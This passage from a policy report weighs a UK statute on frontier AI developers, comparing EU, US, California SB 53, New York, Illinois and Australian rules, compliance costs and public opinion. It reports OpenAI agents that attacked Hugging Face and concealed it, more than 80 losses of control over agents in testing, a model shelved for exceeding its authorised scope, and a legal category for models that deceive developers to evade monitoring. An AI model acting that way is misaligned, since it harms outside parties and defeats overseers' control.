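Britain could accept documents that developers already file elsewhere. Caputo and colleagues recommend relying on credible assurances from foreign regulators while keeping a power to act in emergencies. California's frontier AI law already takes a similar approach by letting the state accept compliance with a suitable federal standard in place of its own rules on incident reports.

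EU filings would be easier for the UK to accept. Developers could send the British regulator the same model report they give the AI Office, prepared under a published legal standard. They would have to send it themselves, because the AI Office must keep what it receives confidential. However, developers may give the AI Office less than they give AISI. RUSI found them reluctant to let the AI Office test their models because it is a regulator, and they might be reluctant to let a British regulator do so too.

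Britain would find it harder to rely on American evaluations. The June executive order uses a classified threshold to decide which models the US government previews, so Britain could not check whether a model had been left out. Former US officials told the Associated Press that staff at the testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, though this does not prove that politics has altered any result. British ministers would also have to trust findings they might not be allowed to read.

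National institutes could also share their own tests. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said in April that Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters. Sharing could spare each country from building its own expensive cyber range. But it cannot replace access to the models, because if Washington excludes every foreign institute, none of them will have results to share. A South Korean official told MLex that US control over releases had already caused unease among the leading institutes.

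### The Manchester Compact and Australia's plan

Burnham hopes to reach a wider agreement, the Manchester Compact, at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. The G20 includes the US, China and the EU, so its members govern nearly all the leading developers. If they agreed that developers should report incidents and accept independent checks, a British law would look less like an attempt by the UK to govern American companies.

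G20 agreements need consensus and have no legal force, and Trump has already rejected global control of AI. Even an agreement that the US once supported may not hold. In 2021 the G20 endorsed a 15% minimum tax on large multinational companies, and Britain put it into law. The Trump administration later rejected the deal, and in June 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American groups from the tax's main rules. An AI compact could similarly bind most countries but leave out the most important companies.

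The international convention that the Commons committee wants would bind the countries that ratified it, but it would take longer than a compact, and the US could decline to join. Britain could still negotiate a narrower promise from the US, for example that AISI would receive models within a fixed number of days after American testers had finished. That would fit the policy the US official described to Politico, under which partners get models after American review.

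Australia faces the same problem with a smaller market. On 10 November 2026 its government announced mandatory safety and security requirements for frontier companies operating there. These companies would have to allow independent evaluation and report incidents promptly, and a new regulator would enforce the rules. Piper Alderman notes that a parliamentary committee then recommended giving Australian agencies early access to models trained in Australia. A developer could avoid that rule by training its models elsewhere.

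The committee heard that export controls and suppliers' decisions could cut off even close allies' access to models. It suggested that companies training models offshore could comply through the network of safety institutes. This would make Australia partly dependent on AISI, whose own access depends on American companies and, since June, on the White House.

Countries would have more influence over foreign developers with common rules than with separate ones. Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea together have about 310 million people, more than two-thirds of the EU's population. A developer willing to give up one of these markets might hesitate to give up all five. No such group has agreed to require the same tests, and each government would have to risk a dispute with the United States for the sake of the others.

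## Do such duties change what developers do, and what do they cost?

A UK statute would be worth its costs only if it made companies disclose more or take more care. Researchers have several years of evidence on voluntary promises but much less on binding duties, because California's frontier AI law took effect only in January 2026 and the European Commission could not enforce its own rules until that August.

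### How well companies kept their promises

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta agreed to assess severe risks from their models and to decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable. They promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework explaining its approach before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

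Nine months after that deadline, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published a framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) had counted 12 frameworks in May. So no other signatory seems to have published one in the following six months, unless the later paper relied on an old count.

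Publishing a framework is also easier than following one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria and gave them low scores. They accept that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power, but vague commitments made it difficult to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. For example, a company that promises "appropriate" safeguards can defend almost any decision as consistent with that promise.

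Google let the public use an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but was late to publish its first safety report for the model, which came out about three weeks later. In August, 60 British MPs and peers accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. The company said it was honouring them, and nobody had the power to decide who was right.

A company can also withdraw a promise. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. Legislation could reduce this competitive pressure, because a careful company would not lose ground to a careless one by following a rule that bound them both.

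Developers have also shown restraint without a legal duty. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. But California was investigating OpenAI at the time, and the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what a developer would do without such heavy scrutiny.

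### What the American state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but only California's is in force so far. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and defines developers with annual revenue above $500 million as "large".

| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it | When |
|---|---|---|
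| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it | Large developers | Review every year; publish changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Publish a report on each new model | All frontier developers; large ones must summarise their risk assessments | Before or at release |
| Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
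| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | At all times |

The Act makes a developer's promises legally binding but lets the developer decide most of what it promises. A framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, the security of model weights and risks from internal use, but the Act doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. If Anthropic's pause pledge had been part of its framework under the Act, the company could still have dropped it by publishing the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

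The Act would have made it harder for Google to publish its Gemini report late. It requires developers to publish the report by the time they make a model available to others, and has no specific exemption for experimental versions. But it exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so a company might describe an early public release as an evaluation to avoid the deadline.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. Three of its four categories require actual harm. They cover loss of control that kills or injures someone, theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from one incident. The Hugging Face attack fitted none of these. OpenAI might have had to report it under the fourth category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get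 round controls or monitoring, because the agents had concealed what they did. But that category applies only if the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can bring the case. Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less must also report incidents, but the Act has no equivalent fine for their violations, even for hiding an incident.

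New York's RAISE Act requires developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An early version of the bill also required outside evaluation, but legislators removed this after fierce opposition, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. Developers must now say only whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois kept a requirement for outside evaluation in its law, SB 315, and audits there begin in 2028.

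CSIS found that the strictest state bills had failed and that the modest ones that passed mirrored existing industry practice. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* similarly concludes that much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow. Perfect compliance by OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore be poor evidence that the law had changed their behaviour. Better evidence should come from companies that had never published a framework, and from whether any company quietly stops doing what its framework describes.

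### Evidence from California's first year

California has not yet published an official count of reports under SB 53. Its Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of incidents every year from 1 January 2027. The Act exempts the reports from the state's public records law, which protects sensitive details but prevents outsiders from checking how many incidents a particular company has reported.

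More information has emerged from a lawsuit. At the end of September 2026, California subpoenaed OpenAI for information about cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company on 16 November. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and the state has not shown that each one was an attack on an outsider.

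Most of the 80 would probably fall outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. An investigator can ask about events that a narrow reporting duty misses, which is a good reason for a British statute to include information notices as well as automatic reports. But a developer may not answer a legal demand. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office was still waiting for replies to "detailed questions" when it sued.

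The suit's two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, rest on laws much older than SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing. If the court agrees, a company's statements about safety could have legal consequences even where no AI law requires the company to make them.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI also said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

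The penalties sought look small if a court counts each loss of control as one violation. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and it has named two OpenAI bodies:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

The total would be far higher if the court instead counted every misleading statement, or every customer who saw one. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and to change how it operates. Either order could cost the company much more than a fine under SB 53.

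SB 53 does not let private parties sue over a missing report, but four campaign groups have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders, not damages. A developer could comply fully with SB 53 and still have to defend its conduct in court, because the act leaves developers' duties under other laws intact.

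California's government has already decided that disclosure is not enough. On 18 November it published recommendations for further legislation, including safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). That was less than 11 months after SB 53 took effect and before the state had published its first summary of incidents.

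### Does anyone check the disclosures?

Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend the Californian approach. Governments that act early may choose ineffective rules, and governments that wait may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to ease this problem by letting companies design their own safety practices and making them disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify what they claim. (Since working on the paper, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers OpenAI.)

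The advocacy group ARI disputes the last part. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of the Act supports ARI, since it requires state officials to review incident reports but doesn't let them test a model or inspect a laboratory. Ziosi and colleagues also say California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

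Outside audits could fill this gap. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required developers to have yearly audits of whether they followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have begun in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. Illinois has given auditors two years less to prepare than the California draft would have.

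California adopted two more AI laws in September 2026. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, one creates a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and the other creates a state register of auditors, with standards for independence. The laws should make it easier to find a credible auditor, but CBS News does not describe any duty on frontier developers to hire one.

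The companies have since promised to use auditors anyway. On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Under it, each company is to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so a company that dismissed its auditor would face embarrassment and perhaps the President's disapproval, but no legal penalty under the accord. Still, a company that has agreed to this audit would find it hard to argue that a similar one in Britain was impossible.

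An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework could approve a weak one. A British statute could avoid this by requiring auditors to check both whether the company followed its framework and whether that was enough to keep risk within the level set by ministers. The second check is harder, and few auditors are qualified to do it.

### The cost of compliance

The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reports that the state's justice department expected the bill to cost it about $1.1 million in the first financial year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. At the same cost per post, a British regulator with 100 staff would cost $25 million a year, less than a third of what AISI appears to receive. The actual cost would probably be higher, because engineers who can test frontier models earn more than most civil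 servants.

Claims about developers' costs often come from people with a stake in the answer. The Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, told legislators that its requirements were minimal compared with what large companies already did voluntarily. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, which represents technology companies, opposed the bill. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that complying with its proposed rules would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk AI system worth about €170,000, or roughly 4%. That percentage shouldn't be applied to a frontier model, because the estimate was for products such as recruitment software and predates the EU's duties for general-purpose models.

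An invented example shows how the cost would vary with the size of the company. Suppose a developer employs 50 people on compliance, at £300,000 each, and spends £10 million a year on outside testing and audits:

50 × £300,000 + £10 million = £25 million

For the developer in earlier examples, with a turnover of £20 billion, that is 0.125% of a year's revenue. For a company with a turnover of about £380 million, just enough to count as "large" in California, it is 6.6%. The smaller company might need fewer staff, but it would still have to run many of the same tests. A British statute could let it submit simpler documents while still requiring it to test its most dangerous models.

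Delaying a model's release would probably cost a large developer more than the paperwork would. If a new model would bring in £1 billion in its first year, a 30-day delay would postpone about £82 million of revenue, more than three times the compliance budget in the example. Much of that money would still arrive later, unless customers had chosen a rival in the meantime. There would be no delay if AISI could finish its tests while the developer was still running its own.

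### Would Britain lose investment or wait longer for new models?

SB 53 has not visibly driven investors away from California. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that the state had attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, the first year the law was in force. The newspaper says this was about 90% of all American venture capital, but also says it was three times the total for all other states combined, which would make it 75%.

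The Californian investment figures are better evidence against predictions of disaster than evidence that a UK law would do no harm. Half the money was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which were already based in San Francisco, and investors might have put in more without the law. A company also cannot escape SB 53 just by moving its headquarters, because the Act defines a frontier developer by the model it trains. Britain has fewer frontier developers to keep, and its law would require more of them than California's does.

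The Civitas Institute objects more broadly to state laws on how companies train their models. It argues that if California covers the wrong technology by mistake, people everywhere lose the products that companies would otherwise have built. A British law could have the same effect if it changed how a company trained a model used worldwide. Limiting the law to a few frontier developers would reduce this risk, as would requiring evidence without dictating training methods.

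A UK statute would be more likely to delay new models for British customers than SB 53 is for Californians. A developer can publish its Californian report on the day it releases a model, so SB 53 doesn't delay the release. A British requirement for outside testing before release could delay it, particularly if the testers were short of staff. A deadline for the testers, like the one in the American bill on National Security Agency access, would limit the delay.

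### Box-ticking and outdated rules

A disclosure law can produce long documents without changing what developers do. SB 53 may even encourage vague frameworks, because it fines companies for breaking their own frameworks, and a company's lawyers could reduce that risk by removing precise promises. The ban on false statements would not prevent this if the vaguer framework were accurate. A British statute could specify the minimum contents of a framework and let the regulator reject one that was too vague to check.

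The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A rule requiring companies to describe their tests can remain useful as the tests change, while a rule that names a particular test may soon be obsolete. But a company that only has to describe its tests can choose easy ones. Parliament could put the duty to test in the Act and leave the choice of tests to guidance that the regulator updates.

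The definition of a frontier model can also go out of date. A month after SB 53 became law, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded the law's compute threshold. DeepSeek's latest models were not among them, although US government tests had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaks than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. California's Department of Technology must review the Act's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It can recommend changes, but only legislators can make them.

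### What would be new for a developer that already complies elsewhere?

The table covers a hypothetical developer that sells its models in Britain, the EU and California, has signed the EU's Code of Practice and is about to train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The right-hand column is inferred from the British proposals described in earlier sections.

| Stage | Already required | New work in Britain |
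|---|---|---|
| Training | EU: notice within two weeks of learning that the model will meet the threshold | Notice before training starts |
| Internal deployment | California: summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk | Evidence that controls work, before staff use the model |
| Release | EU: full model report. California: published summary | Independent review, and time for outside testing |
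| Incidents | EU: first report in 2 to 15 days. California: usually 15 days | Faster reports on more types of incident, plus near misses |
| Later changes | EU: updated documents. California: new report after a substantial modification | New assessment if later tests contradict earlier ones |

The training notice would take little work, because the developer must already estimate its training computation to know whether EU law applies. The developer could also reuse most of its safety framework. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish but requires them to keep the unredacted text for five years, so the developer would already have a complete version to send to a British regulator in confidence.

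A 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would add little work for a company that must meet the same deadline in New York from January 2027. The wider definition of an incident would add more, because California's duty applies mainly after death, injury or catastrophic damage, while a British list might include every unauthorised entry into someone else's system. The developer would need software to search its agents' records for such events, and staff to judge the results. It arguably needs both already, since OpenAI took days to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

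Most of the new cost would come from rules on internal deployment and on testing before release. California asks developers for a summary of any assessment they have made of the risks from internal deployment, and lets them propose their own schedule for sending it. A British rule that required evidence before internal deployment could delay a developer's research as well as its sales. Outside testing would be less of a change for developers that already give AISI early access, provided AISI's tests counted towards the legal requirement.

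Even if Britain accepted the EU's model report, the developer would still need separate legal advice in each place. The EU's "serious incident" and California's "critical safety incident" mean different things, and a British definition would add a third meaning.

### What the British public thinks

Two surveys suggest strong support in Britain for regulating AI, though both took place before the incidents of 2026. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults for the campaign group ControlAI, and 87% supported a law requiring AI developers to prove that their systems were safe before release. The sampling error for a survey of that size is usually less than two percentage points.

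The wording matters more than the sample. Few people would say they wanted companies to release unsafe systems, and ControlAI wants stricter laws. The result shows that the principle is popular, but not how many people would still support such a law if it delayed a product they use or led a company to leave Britain.

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked 3,513 UK residents in late 2024 what would make them more comfortable with AI, and 72% chose laws and regulation, up from 62% in an earlier survey. Separately, 88% said it was important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm to the public. A law limited to the three disclosure duties would not give them that power.
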